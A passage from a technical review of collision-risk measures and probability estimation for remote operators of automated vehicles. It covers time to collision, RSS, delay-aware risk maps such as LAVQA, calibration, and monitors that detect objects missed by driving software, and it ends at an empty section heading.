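Any measure that extends each road user's present course in a straight line fails when a vehicle turns. A robotaxi about to turn left across the path of an oncoming car is still pointing down its own lane, so a straight-line forecast shows the two passing safely side by side. Halfway through the turn, the same forecast may show the robotaxi hitting a parked car that it will miss. The calculation should use the ADS's planned path, which the vehicle can send to the control room.

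Other drivers' intentions are unknown, so Puphal and colleagues use a map to list the paths open to each car, such as straight on, left and right. They calculate the risk for each combination of paths and keep the highest. This accounts for a dangerous turn, but it gives an unlikely turn the same weight as a likely one, which is a reason to estimate the probability of each path instead.

Westhofen and colleagues used an unprotected left turn to show how to choose among the 43 measures. They needed to rank simulated versions of the turn by danger, and preferred simple physical models of motion. They excluded TTC and headway early, and also RSS, because its yes-or-no result cannot rank the versions. Fourteen measures remained, including PET, predicted PET and required deceleration. The selection rests largely on expert judgement, and a live display could not use ordinary PET.

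Pedestrians can stop, start or turn within a step. In *Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments* (2025), people walked near an automated vehicle that ran along a fixed track. The researchers could calculate PET only for people who crossed in front of the vehicle. They could also calculate TTC for people who walked towards the track and stopped before reaching it, but TTC was undefined whenever the pedestrian and the vehicle were not on a collision course.

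A pedestrian standing at the kerb therefore has an infinite TTC. In the earlier example, where a pedestrian steps out 35 metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h, the TTC would fall from infinity to 2.5 seconds as she entered the car's path. A display has to treat a missing value as meaning only that there is no collision course at present, because the pedestrian may be about to step out.

Steering can sometimes avoid a collision that braking cannot. In the first car-following example, if both cars are 1.8 metres wide and directly in line, the rear car would need a sideways acceleration of 0.4 m/s² to move clear within the 3 seconds, whereas braking would require 1.33 m/s². *Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration* (2026) bases a measure on this idea. The measure is the smallest constant change in the two road users' relative motion, in any direction,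 that would prevent the collision. It suits junctions better than a one-dimensional closing speed. However, an easy swerve does not help if another car occupies the next lane.

### What counts as dangerous

A measure can be used as a warning only after someone sets a threshold, and the same threshold can cover very different situations. The three below all have a TTC of 3 seconds.

| Situation | Gap | Closing speed | Required deceleration |
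|---|---|---|---|
| Car creeping up to a slow queue | 6 m | 2 m/s | 0.33 m/s² |
| Car following another, as in the example | 24 m | 8 m/s | 1.33 m/s² |
| Car approaching a stopped vehicle at 72 km/h | 60 m | 20 m/s | 3.33 m/s² |

A rule that flags any TTC of 3 seconds or less picks out all three, while one that flags required deceleration above 3 m/s² picks out only the last. *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2024) gives similar examples from real traffic. A TTC of 3 seconds may be dangerous at motorway speeds but ordinary for cars slowing towards a city junction, and a PET of 2 seconds is risky between cars but common among cyclists.

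The three situations also differ in how severe a crash would be, but none of the five measures captures this. Westhofen and colleagues cite a formula by Joksch that estimates the chance that a crash between two vehicles is fatal as (Δ*v* ÷ 31.74)⁴, where Δ*v* is a vehicle's change in speed on impact, in metres per second. When two cars of equal weight collide, each changes speed by about half the closing speed. If nobody brakes, the chance is then about 1 in 4,000 in the second situation and 1 in 100 in the third.

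The RSS formula calculates the threshold for what is too close, but the result depends on assumptions that someone still has to choose. In the first example, the safe distance is 29 metres if the car behind can brake at 8 m/s², and 75 metres if it manages only 3. With a response time of 2.25 seconds instead of 0.5, it is 116 metres. Westhofen and colleagues add that RSS has known gaps on slopes and changing road surfaces, and does not account for sensor errors.

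Measures based on worst-case assumptions rarely miss a real danger, but they also flag a lot of harmless driving as dangerous. These false alarms may be acceptable when engineers filter recordings for later study, but are harder to accept on an operator's screen, where each one takes attention away from another vehicle.

### How well the measures predict crashes

Researchers have mostly checked these measures in two ways, and only the second is close to what a display has to do. The first is to test whether places with many recorded conflicts also have many crashes. *PRISA* describes a US government program that calculates TTC and PET from simulated traffic, and cites later studies in which the program's conflict counts correlated significantly with crash records at junctions with traffic lights. Such evidence can help a city decide which junction to rebuild, but it doesn't show whether an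 operator can use the measures to tell that a particular car is about to crash.

The second approach replays real events to see whether a measure would have given a warning. Jiao and colleagues did this with the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, which recorded ordinary American drivers over two years in the early 2000s and catalogued 68 crashes and 760 near-crashes. They compared TTC, required deceleration and a stopping-distance measure with their own measure, which learns how much space drivers normally keep in given conditions and rates a gap by how unusual it is. They report that their measure, which they had trained on lane changes on German motorways, gave effective warnings and performed at least as well as the older measures.

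Because of gaps and errors in the sensor data, Jiao and colleagues could reconstruct only 180 events from the catalogue. They used 66 near-crashes for the comparison and left out the crashes, for which the data were less reliable. Of the near-crashes, 47 involved a vehicle in front, 17 a vehicle behind and 2 a vehicle in the next lane. No crossing or turning conflicts remained, so the result supports these measures for cars in a line but provides no evidence about the junction cases where TTC is weakest.

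*Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same team, covers more traffic situations. It introduces a generalised surrogate safety measure, which also learns from everyday driving. The measure was more accurate than existing ones and gave more timely warnings in rear-end, merging and crossing conflicts. The factors that raised its risk estimate most were the direction of the other road user, the condition of the road surface and how the vehicles had moved over the previous second. The usual form of TTC uses neither the road surface nor past movement, which may explain part of the difference.

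*HERMES* cites a 2024 study by Chen and others in which time to collision (TTC) became a worse predictor beyond about two seconds ahead. On-board braking can work within two seconds, but a remote operator with a total delay of 2.25 seconds needs more warning, so TTC is least reliable over the range in which the operator could still use it.

No value of TTC corresponds to a known chance of a crash. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that the simple motion measures take little computation and are easy to interpret, but that their values come from assumptions about motion and not from calibration against real collisions. If a display converted a TTC of 3 seconds to "30% risk", the percentage would be made up. Westhofen and colleagues found that many of the measures they reviewed had no published evidence for properties such as validity, and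 called for more testing.

### What an operator can read directly

TTC and headway are in seconds, so an operator can compare them directly with their own response time. "Closing, 3 s" is a clear label for a TTC of 3 seconds. An infinite TTC should be labelled "not closing" rather than "safe", because two cars 6 metres apart can have an infinite TTC without being safe.

The time left before braking has to start, which Westhofen and colleagues list as time to brake, may be more useful. In the first example, it is 2.3 seconds if the vehicle can brake at 6 m/s². An operator with a delay of 2.25 seconds would have less than a tenth of a second to spare, which is not obvious from a TTC of 3 seconds. Published thresholds for this measure range from 0.4 to 1 second, which would be far too late for someone in a control room.

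Few people have a feel for metres per second squared, so operators can grasp required deceleration more easily as a percentage of the available braking. In the example, the car needs 22% of its braking now and 89% after 2.25 seconds. At 100%, braking alone can only just prevent the collision. The value used for available braking has to reflect the road surface, or the percentage will be too low in the rain.

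Predicted post-encroachment time works better as a sentence or a drawing than as a number alone, because the operator also needs to see who goes first, as in "Cyclist clears 0.4 s before the car". The RSS distance is easiest to understand as a line drawn to length on the road beside the actual gap, with the RSS distance at 56 metres and the gap at 24. The label should explain that the RSS distance allows for a sudden stop ahead, so a shorter gap does not necessarily mean that a collision is imminent.

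Puphal and colleagues go further and give the driver advice. Their display shows the driver's speed beside a recommended one, such as the highest speed from which the car can still stop gently at a line. If the line is 25 metres away and the car brakes at 2 m/s², that speed is 10 m/s. They say only that the system could help drivers understand and anticipate risks. A remote assistant who cannot control the speed would need different advice, such as whether to withhold approval for a manoeuvre.

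## Estimating the probability of a collision, including the operator's delay

A collision probability is the estimated chance, from 0 to 1, that a vehicle and another object will occupy the same space within a stated time. An operator cannot work it out from a time to collision (TTC) of 3 seconds alone. Software has to forecast where each road user might go and estimate how wrong that forecast could be. For a remote operator, the forecast has to extend past the moment when the operator's response takes effect.

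### From detections to a probability

Suppose a robotaxi is waiting to turn left across the path of an oncoming car. The calculation takes five steps.

1. The software detects the oncoming car and estimates its position, size, heading and speed.
2. It predicts several paths that the car might take and gives each a weight. Here, the car keeps its speed (60%), slows down (30%) or speeds up (10%).
3. It spreads each path out by its uncertainty. The usual choice is a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, that widens the further ahead the forecast reaches.
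4. It compares each path with the robotaxi's planned path and works out the chance that the two vehicles overlap. Assume that this is 2% if the car keeps its speed, 0.1% if it slows down and 40% if it speeds up.
5. It multiplies each chance by the weight of its path and adds the results: 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.052, or about 5%.

The least likely path contributes three-quarters of the total. If the software had missed that path and split its weight between the other two, the total would have been about 1.4%. Public benchmarks for prediction software test for this kind of mistake. The two that *ModeSeq* (2024) uses allow at most six predicted paths per road user and count how often none of them is close to the path actually taken. One group of scores also drops when a program gives a high weight to a wrong path or a low weight to the right one. Undetected road users add nothing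 to the total, so engineers also build separate systems to monitor the driving software.

The spread in step 3 depends on the type of road user. *Risk-Based Filtering of Valuable Driving Situations in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset* (2025) gives cars and bicycles, but not pedestrians, a large and growing uncertainty along their direction of travel. The growth in the spread matters. In simulations with a robot on a fixed path, *ColNav* (2026) compared collision checkers that widened the margin around each moving object over time with checkers that kept it constant. Starting with a wider constant margin hardly reduced the share of collisions missed. When the objects manoeuvred, the best checker allowed for errors in the motion model as well as in measured speed.

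For step 4, *Collision Probability Estimation for Optimization-based Vehicular Motion Planning* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2025) defines the collision probability at one instant as the total probability of the other vehicle having a position and heading at which the two vehicles' outlines overlap. Many earlier methods treated the heading as known, although a car at a slight angle takes up more of the road's width.

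### How delay changes the result

In one dimension, the calculation needs only two numbers. Let *c* be the predicted clearance between two vehicles and *σ* its standard deviation, a measure of how far the true value typically lies from the prediction. A collision happens if the true clearance is below zero, so the probability is

*P* = Φ(−*c* ÷ *σ*)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. With a predicted clearance of 3 metres and a standard deviation of 1 metre, zero is three standard deviations away and the probability is about 0.1%. Suppose that the operator then takes longer to answer. The predicted clearance at the moment of execution falls to 2 metres and the standard deviation grows to 2.5 metres. Zero is now only 0.8 standard deviations away, and the probability is about 21%.

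| Predicted clearance | Standard deviation | Collision probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 1 m | 0.1% |
| 2 m | 1 m | 2.3% |
| 3 m | 2.5 m | 11.5% |
| 2 m | 2.5 m | 21% |

The middle rows change one number at a time. Losing a metre of clearance raises the probability to 2.3%, while the extra uncertainty alone raises it to 11.5%. A display that advanced every road user's position to account for the delay, but did not widen the forecasts, would miss most of the added risk.

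The operator's delay is also unknown in advance. If half of the answers arrive at the earlier time and half at the later, the average probability of a collision is about 11%. A designer who uses the typical delay will understate the risk whenever the operator takes longer.

### When more uncertainty lowers the probability

The formula above counts any negative clearance as a collision, even when one vehicle would already be past the other. Suppose two vehicles collide if their centres are within 2 metres of each other along one line, and the predicted distance between the centres is 5 metres. The clearance is then 3 metres, and with a standard deviation of 1 metre the probability of a collision is 0.1%, as before. The probability peaks at about 19% when the standard deviation is just under 5 metres, then falls to 8% at 20 metres. Forecasts on the road can be that uncertain. If the other driver's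 acceleration has a standard deviation of 1.6 m/s², the car's position after five seconds has a standard deviation of 20 metres.

Satellite operators have long called this effect probability dilution. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) point out in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* that it implies, absurdly, that worse tracking data make a satellite safer. They explain that the arithmetic is correct, but the probability describes the analyst's knowledge, not randomness in the orbits. They recommend drawing a region of uncertainty around each satellite and moving one of the satellites if the regions overlap.

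The effect can also cause problems near the ground. Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026), in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, simulated a robot crossing a corridor full of pedestrians and deliberately exaggerated its uncertainty. In the densest crowd, exaggerating only the uncertainty about the pedestrians made the robot move slowly and carefully, and it succeeded in 95% of runs. When they also exaggerated the uncertainty about the robot's position, the average predicted risk halved, the robot sped up and its success rate fell to 67%.

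*Continuous Risk Measures for Driving Support* (2023) describes the same decline for cars at longer forecast times, and uses the highest probability anywhere in the forecast as its risk measure. This prevents a distant, uncertain part of the forecast from hiding a nearer danger, but it does not help if the whole forecast is uncertain. A remote display should therefore show the width of the forecast as well as the probability. An operator might reasonably accept an 8% probability of collision from a precise forecast of a narrow miss, but ask the car to wait if the same 8% comes from a forecast 20 metres wide.

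### Adding up risk over several seconds

The overlap test gives the probability of a collision at one instant, but an operator wants to know the chance of a crash in the next few seconds. Adding the probabilities for successive instants counts the same crash repeatedly, because a path that overlaps the car at 2.0 seconds probably still overlaps it at 2.1. If the probability is 10% at each of ten instants and the same paths are responsible each time, the overall probability is 10%, whereas treating the instants as independent gives 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%.

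Altendorfer and Wilkmann (2017), in *A New Approach To Estimate The Collision Probability For Automotive Applications*, solve this by counting only the moment when the other vehicle crosses the car's boundary from outside, which gives a collision rate per second. Adding up this rate over three seconds gives an upper limit on the probability of a crash in that time. They checked the method against simulations of three million random paths for each starting position. In one simulation, the other vehicle started 10 metres ahead, and more than 60% of the paths hit the car within six seconds. They also found that the overlap probability could peak after the vehicles had already touched, too late to be a warning.

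In *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation through Gauss-Legendre Cubature and Non-Homogeneous Poisson Processes*, Weiss and Behl (2025) compared several methods with a dense simulation of 2,000 random paths, using 446 overtaking manoeuvres from a Formula One video game. Treating collisions at different instants as independent gave an average error of 45 percentage points. Their own method, which converts the probability at each instant into a rate and then adds the rates, had an average error of 6.5 points.

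The result of that conversion depends on the unit of time, because a probability added up over seconds is a quantity in seconds. Altendorfer and Wilkmann had already identified this weakness in simpler methods. For a steady overlap probability of 10% over three seconds, the Weiss and Behl formula gives 28% with time measured in seconds, but 96% with time measured in tenths of a second. The formula worked well for six-second overtaking manoeuvres, but anyone using it for city traffic would have to check it again.

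### Sampling, formulas and worst cases

Sampling, or the Monte Carlo method, draws many random futures from the forecast and calculates the fraction that end in a collision. It works for vehicles and forecasts of any shape. Its error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many samples. If the true probability is 21%, estimates from a thousand samples typically vary by about 1.3 percentage points between calculations. If the true probability is 0.1%, there is a 37% chance that a thousand samples contain no collision, in which case the display would show zero.

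Importance sampling reduces this problem by sampling dangerous futures more often and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. *Evaluating Trajectory Collision Probability through Adaptive Importance Sampling for Safe Motion Planning* (2016) used it to estimate a simulated aeroplane's collision probability at 0.4%, with a narrow margin of error, in under two seconds.

Gaussian formulas replace the random draws with a direct calculation. Tolksdorf and colleagues cover each vehicle with a row of overlapping circles, which simplifies the geometry and guarantees that the result is never too low for the given forecast. Their method ran more than 20 times faster than sampling with 10,000 draws, and repeating the calculation gave the same answer every time. With two circles per vehicle, it noticeably overstated the risk when cars passed in opposite lanes. Using three changed the result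 by up to about ten percentage points.

Other shortcuts are less accurate. In one test in *Safe motion planning with environment uncertainty* (2023), the collision probability was 4.6%, while two older formulas gave 5.8% and 33%. The limit in the test was 9%, so a planner using the second formula would have rejected an acceptable position.

The worst-case approach calculates a reachable set rather than a probability. The set contains every place a road user could get to within stated limits on acceleration and steering. If the vehicle's path stays outside the set, no collision is possible within those limits. *SanDRA* (2025) states that its version of this guarantee requires other road users to behave consistently with the assumed traffic rules and models. The set may therefore not cover a driver who runs a red light.

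Widening the acceleration limits quickly makes the set of reachable positions too large to be useful. After three seconds, a car accelerating at 10 m/s² could be 45 metres further ahead than if it had held its speed, compared with 9 metres at 2 m/s². *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses limits based on typical driving, because full physical limits would flag nearly every object as a collision risk.

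| Method | Accuracy | Example of computing time | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | High with many samples, poor for rare collisions | 55 ms for 2,000 paths (Weiss and Behl) | May be too low by chance |
| Gaussian formula | Varies widely between formulas | 1 ms (Weiss and Behl) | Some versions are never too low |
| Reachable set | Gives yes or no, with no probability | About 100 ms for 3 s ahead (*Online monitoring for safe pedestrian-vehicle interactions*); 457 ms for 1.65 s ahead (Das and Ornik) | High, often excessive |

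In the last row, *Online monitoring for safe pedestrian-vehicle interactions* (2019) ran its calculation on a vehicle's own computer. Its sets contained the real path between 92% and 99% of the time in replayed simulations, so even a "worst-case" set can be too narrow if it starts from an overconfident estimate of the present position. Das and Ornik (2026), in *Fast Direction-Conditioned Reachability for Motion Prediction Under Model Uncertainty*, cut the calculation time from 457 to 154 milliseconds by calculating only how far another vehicle could move in one direction, such as towards the robot.

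Calculation speed matters less for one operator's screen than for a fleet, because nobody can read a number that changes a thousand times a second. A control room that calculated the risk for 40 vehicles, each with 20 objects around it, would need 800 calculations per update. On hardware like that of Weiss and Behl, these would take 44 seconds by sampling and 0.8 seconds with their formula. It would be more practical for each vehicle to do its own calculations and send the results.

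Combining worst-case and probabilistic methods may work better than using either alone. *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes software for motorway driving that first looks up whether the car could avoid a collision even if the other driver tried to cause one. If it could, the software declares the encounter safe; if not, it calculates a probability. Harmless encounters should therefore produce fewer false alarms. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) instead uses the two methods for different parts of the forecast. On recorded city drives, planning for the worst case during the first second and weighting later outcomes by probability gave an average collision rate of 0.07%, compared with 0.17% when using probabilities throughout and 0.19% when planning for the worst case for all three seconds.

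### LAVQA's delay-dependent risk map

*LAVQA* (latency-aware visual question answering; Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes the operator's delay in the collision probability. When the car is unsure what to do, it sends the operator a view from above and a short question, such as whether it can turn before a pedestrian reaches the crossing. The operator chooses one of a few answers, such as turn or stop. The car's planner carries out the answer unless it is out of date or physically impossible.

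Xie and colleagues use *τ* for the decision latency. For a possible answer, the software works out where the car would be after *τ* seconds, forecasts where the other road user would be at that moment, and calculates the chance that the two overlap. They call this the latency-induced collision probability. An answer counts as safe for that delay if this probability is below a threshold, *λ*. In the tests *λ* was 0.3, which is far too high for use on a road.

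The Latency-Induced Collision Map (LICOM) shows collision probabilities across a whole area. The software divides the road into a grid and gives each cell the highest collision probability of any position the car could occupy in it after the delay. It then lays the map over the view from above, with unsafe areas in red and safe ones in green. As the assumed delay grows, the red area expands and moves along the other vehicle's predicted path. Xie and colleagues drew example maps for overtaking, merging, turning left and going straight on, with delays from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds.

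The software saves time by ignoring places where the other vehicle's predicted probability density is below *λ*, but this could hide real danger. If the density is per square metre, a forecast with a standard deviation of more than about 0.73 metres in each direction stays below a *λ* of 0.3 everywhere, so the map could turn green just because the forecast is imprecise.

### The CARLA tests

Xie and colleagues tested the system in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The car had to merge, turn right or turn left while one other vehicle approached. They report 100 trials per setting, with random starting positions and speeds. The car continued with its original plan during the delay. The operator was simulated by a rule that withheld the manoeuvre and made the car brake if the collision probability was above 0.3. The baseline used the same kind of simulated operator but assumed that its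 answer would take effect at once.

| Manoeuvre | Delay | Collisions, baseline | Collisions, LAVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | 200 ms | 100% | 16.0% |
| Merge | 300 ms | 100% | 37.0% |
| Merge | 400 ms | 100% | 66.0% |
| Right turn | 200 ms | 80.8% | 9.0% |
| Right turn | 300 ms | 82.8% | 34.0% |
| Right turn | 400 ms | 97.3% | 72.8% |
| Left turn | 200 ms | 46.0% | 12.0% |
| Left turn | 300 ms | 49.0% | 16.3% |
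| Left turn | 400 ms | 53.8% | 37.1% |

For right turns with a 200-millisecond delay, the system cut collisions by a factor of nine, the result highlighted in the paper's abstract. With a 400-millisecond delay, it cut them by only a quarter, and nearly three in four turns still ended in a crash.

The table also contains small inconsistencies. The text gives 49.0% as the left-turn baseline at 200 milliseconds, and the published reduction ratios fit only if the table's baselines for 200 and 300 milliseconds are swapped. Rates such as 80.8% cannot come from exactly 100 trials. Neither problem changes the overall pattern.

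The experiment shows that software that allows for a known, short delay brakes in time more often than software that ignores it. It provides no evidence that the coloured map helps people, because no person saw it. The rule used the probability directly, so the results don't account for operators misunderstanding a colour or hesitating. A real operator in the baseline condition would probably have noticed an approaching car and allowed for some of its movement, so the baseline may be unrealistically poor.

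The delays in the collision tests are also much too short. In Mutzenich's experiment, people took 5.81 seconds on average to choose an answer from a monitor, more than fourteen times the longest delay tested. The example maps extend to 2.5 seconds, but Xie and colleagues did not measure collisions at those longer delays.

The short forecast may explain part of the steep decline. It covered 0.4 seconds (40 steps of 0.01 seconds), so at the longest delay it ended just as the operator's response took effect. The car started 90 metres from the manoeuvre and drove straight for five seconds, an average of 18 m/s if it covered the whole distance. Braking to a stop from that speed at 6 m/s² takes three seconds. In the merging test, the true risk began to rise at 5.4 seconds and peaked at about 5.7, which would be too late for any human operator. A forecast of several seconds might give better results,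 although it would be much more uncertain.

The software also counts only the obstacle nearest to the car. If a cyclist close by has a 5% chance of being hit and a faster car further away has a 30% chance, the map would show 5%. If the two risks are independent, the chance of hitting at least one is 1 − 0.95 × 0.7, or about 34%. Serfling and colleagues combined the collision probabilities for pedestrians this way in the robot experiment, so the omission is not hard to fix.

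Finally, LAVQA's probability applies only to the moment when the operator's answer takes effect. An operator approving a turn needs the risk for the whole manoeuvre, because the car could be clear of everything at that moment and still be halfway through the turn with another vehicle one second away.

### Checking whether 10% means 10%

Collision probabilities are well calibrated if about one in ten events given a 10% probability end in a collision. The standard check is a reliability diagram, which groups forecasts by their stated probability and compares the average in each group with the share that ended in a collision. If a thousand forecasts of about 10% led to 30 collisions, the display overstated the risk by a factor of about three.

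*Beyond the Cube* (2026), which compares ways of estimating collisions between pieces of space debris, adapts the check for small probabilities. It compares stated and true probabilities by their ratio instead of their difference, because 0.2% and 0.1% are only a tenth of a percentage point apart although one is twice the other. It also reports the share of real collisions that a method had given a probability of exactly zero. That figure matters for remote displays too, since an operator has no reason to look at a vehicle marked 0%.

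A single-number score can hide serious errors. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a collision and 0 for none. If one encounter in a thousand ends in a collision, a display that always shows zero gets a Brier score of 0.001, close to the perfect score of 0. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily, and would be infinite for that display.

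Serfling and colleagues used both scores on their robot. With overconfident estimates of its own position and of the pedestrians' movements, the robot predicted an average risk of 0.09% in the densest crowd, but it was too close to someone 4.8% of the time. Even the setting with the best scores predicted 1.6% when the true figure was 4.1%, so the predicted risk would have to be more than doubled to match what happened.

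For road vehicles, the main difficulty is that collisions are rare. Measuring a true collision rate of 0.1% to within about a fifth of its value takes roughly 100 collisions, and so about 100,000 independent encounters. Ten forecasts from one second of the same encounter are not ten independent samples. Test sets with many crashes provide enough collisions but do not represent ordinary driving. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested a braking policy on simulated scenarios that were all dangerous, and acknowledges that measuring realistic false-alarm rates would require much longer driving logs than the public recordings it used.

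Engineers can learn more from ordinary driving by testing the forecast. If a predicted region should contain a pedestrian's position two seconds later 95% of the time, they can check how often it does for the pedestrians the car meets. They can also test predictions that the car will pass within a metre or two of someone, which happens far more often than contact. Passing these tests doesn't prove that the collision probability is right, because rare cases may behave differently, but failing either one shows that something is wrong.

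Successful warnings also distort the record of a display's accuracy. If the display shows a 21% risk of collision and the operator stops the car in time, the log contains a high forecast and no collision. After many such cases, an accurate display appears to exaggerate the risk. The engineer has to compare the forecast with what would have happened without the intervention, usually by replaying the encounter in simulation. The result depends on how realistically the simulated road users behave.

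Predictions that are well calibrated in one place may not be in another. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) compared Waymo's widely used public dataset with separate recordings of robotaxis in Phoenix. Driving behaviour differed between the two even after a correction for measurement error. A company that trains its prediction model on public data should therefore check the model's calibration on the streets where its vehicles drive.

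### Probabilities for different time windows

A collision probability has no clear meaning without its time window. If the chance of a crash is a steady 2% per second, it is 6% over three seconds and 18% over ten, so displays using different windows could show different figures for the same car and all be correct. *Beyond the Cube* notes that the choice of interval affects all its calibration measures, so engineers have to check a three-second forecast against collisions within three seconds.

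A collision probability for one time window generally can't be converted into a probability for another, because risk on the road is rarely steady. A robotaxi waiting to turn may have almost no risk for two seconds and a high risk in the third. A 10% chance over one second usually calls for a faster response than 10% over ten seconds, and it may already be too late for an operator to help. If a control room ranks its vehicles by collision probability, they must all use the same window, and the label should include it, as in "6% within 3 s". The window should also start when the operator's response could take effect, because an operator who needs six seconds can't change anything in a forecast that covers only the next three.

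## Detecting danger that the vehicle's own software has missed

A robotaxi is approaching a crossing. Its software has detected a cyclist at the kerb, but not a pedestrian in dark clothes who is walking into the lane. Suppose that, within three seconds, the car has a 1% chance of hitting the cyclist and a 60% chance of hitting the pedestrian. The chance of hitting at least one of them is about 60%, but the display shows 1% because the software calculates risk only for objects it has detected.

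Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, call such failures silent because the planning software gets no sign that anything is missing. The detector's confidence scores help little, because a missed object may have no score. In their tests, a monitor based on the detector's highest confidence score did worse than guessing, probably because crowded scenes contain both more missed objects and more high-confidence detections.

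Engineers have tried to catch these failures by comparing two detection methods, by training a network to predict when the driving software will make a mistake, and by estimating how often its safeguards fail in the current conditions.

### Comparing two detection methods

An ordinary detector draws boxes around the objects it recognizes in a camera image. *FuzzRisk* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) checks such a detector against a method that looks for anything close to the car, whatever it is. The comparison takes five steps.

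1. A neural network estimates the distance to every point in the image.
2. The software inverts the distances, which makes nearby edges stand out, and subtracts an average view to remove the road just ahead.
3. It traces the remaining edges and draws a box around each shape.
4. It pairs each shape with the closest box from the ordinary detector, then measures how much they overlap and how far their distances differ. A shape without a partner gets the worst score on both.
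5. It averages the scores and converts them into a risk level between 0 and 1.

The last step uses fuzzy logic, in which a distance error can be partly "medium" and partly "high". Liao and colleagues tuned the rules to match a measure of how well the detector's boxes cover the real objects. This measure had closely tracked collision rates in earlier simulations. A risk level of 0.5 therefore does not mean a 50% chance of a collision.

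Averaging can hide a single missed object. If the detector places four cars correctly and misses one pedestrian, the average distance error is 0.2, the same as if it had placed all five objects 20% too far away. An operator's display should instead use the worst mismatch in the vehicle's path.

The tests used 110 scenes of dense traffic from nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings. The percentages below come from the published counts.

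| Conditions | Objects the detector missed | Share of these that the depth method found | Share of the detector's correct detections that the depth method also found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,279 | 30% | 75% |
| Rare objects | 1,253 | 42% | 68% |
| Artificial image noise | 1,381 | 47% | 58% |
| Artificial rain | 922 | 41% | 65% |
| Artificial snow | 1,211 | 35% | 36% |
| Night | 495 | 30% | 19% |

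The depth method found a person in a wheelchair whom the detector kept missing and two people crossing a road in artificial snow. But in ordinary scenes it found 75% of the objects the detector had found and only 30% of those the detector had missed. If the two methods failed independently, these shares would be about equal, as they are in snow. Objects that are hard for one method are evidently often hard for the other. The figures are rough, because the counts imply that the depth method found 51% of all objects in ordinary scenes, but the paper gives 37% elsewhere.

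The detector was weak, missing about half of the objects in ordinary scenes. A robotaxi that also uses lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, would probably miss fewer objects, but the depth method might find a smaller share of those it missed.

Liao and colleagues also tested the system in a simulated car park, where the car slowed down whenever the risk level passed 0.5. It avoided more than 80% of collisions, including one with a cow that the detector had not recognized. They do not report how often the car slowed down unnecessarily, which an operator would need to know before trusting the system's alarms.

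### Predicting the planner's mistakes

*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* introduces RiskMonitor, a small network added to end-to-end planners, which are neural networks that turn sensor data directly into a planned path. During training, these planners receive a penalty, called the collision loss, when a planned path comes too close to another road user. RiskMonitor learns to predict whether this penalty would be above zero. In the tests, the penalty was above zero if the plan would bring the car within one metre of something in the next three seconds, so a "collision" in RiskMonitor's training data can be a near miss.

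One variant, RiskMonitor-T, uses the planner's internal summaries of its plan and of the surrounding road users. The other, RiskMonitor-G, also uses the distances between the planned path and each road user's predicted path.

The researchers trained RiskMonitor-G and RiskMonitor-T on 700 nuScenes scenes and tested them on 150 others, using four planners. They compared the two monitors with several alternatives, including a simple rule that checks whether the plan overlaps any predicted path. The main score was AUROC, the chance that a monitor rates a randomly chosen dangerous plan as riskier than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. RiskMonitor-G scored 0.90 to 0.91, RiskMonitor-T 0.82 to 0.88 and the simple rule 0.72 to 0.79.

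Even the better variant produced many false alarms. At a setting that gave one false alarm every two minutes of driving, it caught between 34% and 54% of the dangerous episodes, depending on the planner. At a setting that gave one every 30 seconds, it caught 71% to 84%. If each of 43 vehicles, roughly Waymo's reported number per agent, raised one false alarm every two minutes, the agent would receive more than 20 a minute.

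### The NeuroNCAP braking test

The researchers then let the monitors control the brakes in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that creates dangerous situations from real recordings. A planner called UniAD drove the car through 20 situations, 50 times each. The first time the risk score reached a threshold, the car braked to a stop and stayed there for the rest of the run. The researchers chose the thresholds using separate scenes, maximizing the share of dangerous moments flagged minus the share of safe moments flagged.

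| Situation | Collisions without a monitor | With RiskMonitor-G | With RiskMonitor-T | With the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary obstacle | 36.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% | 1.4% |
| Road user approaching head-on | 85.2% | 55.6% | 43.6% | 81.6% |
| Road user approaching from the side | 70.0% | 14.8% | 30.0% | 16.8% |
| Average | 63.9% | 23.7% | 26.5% | 33.3% |

The simple rule accounts for about three-quarters of RiskMonitor-G's improvement, so much of the benefit came from acting on predictions that UniAD had already made.

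At the chosen thresholds, RiskMonitor-G wrongly flagged 6% to 20% of the safe moments in the separate scenes, and RiskMonitor-T 7% to 25%. The braking test could not show how these errors would affect driving on the road, because a car could have braked at the start of every dangerous run without penalty. The brakes also responded directly to the score, so the test did not measure whether a remote operator would notice an alarm and act on it.

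It also does not show that RiskMonitor can find objects the planner has missed. In the nuScenes tests, between 11% and 21% of the collisions involved an object that the planner had not detected. At a setting that flagged 10% of safe moments, RiskMonitor-G caught 64% to 78% of these collisions with three of the planners. With UniAD, the planner in the braking test, it caught only 17.5% of them, compared with 79% of the collisions with detected objects. UniAD passes on data only about objects it is tracking. In the braking test, neither variant could raise an alarm when UniAD was tracking nothing, so a car that had failed to see the only pedestrian on an otherwise empty street would get no warning.

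### Estimating how often the safeguards fail

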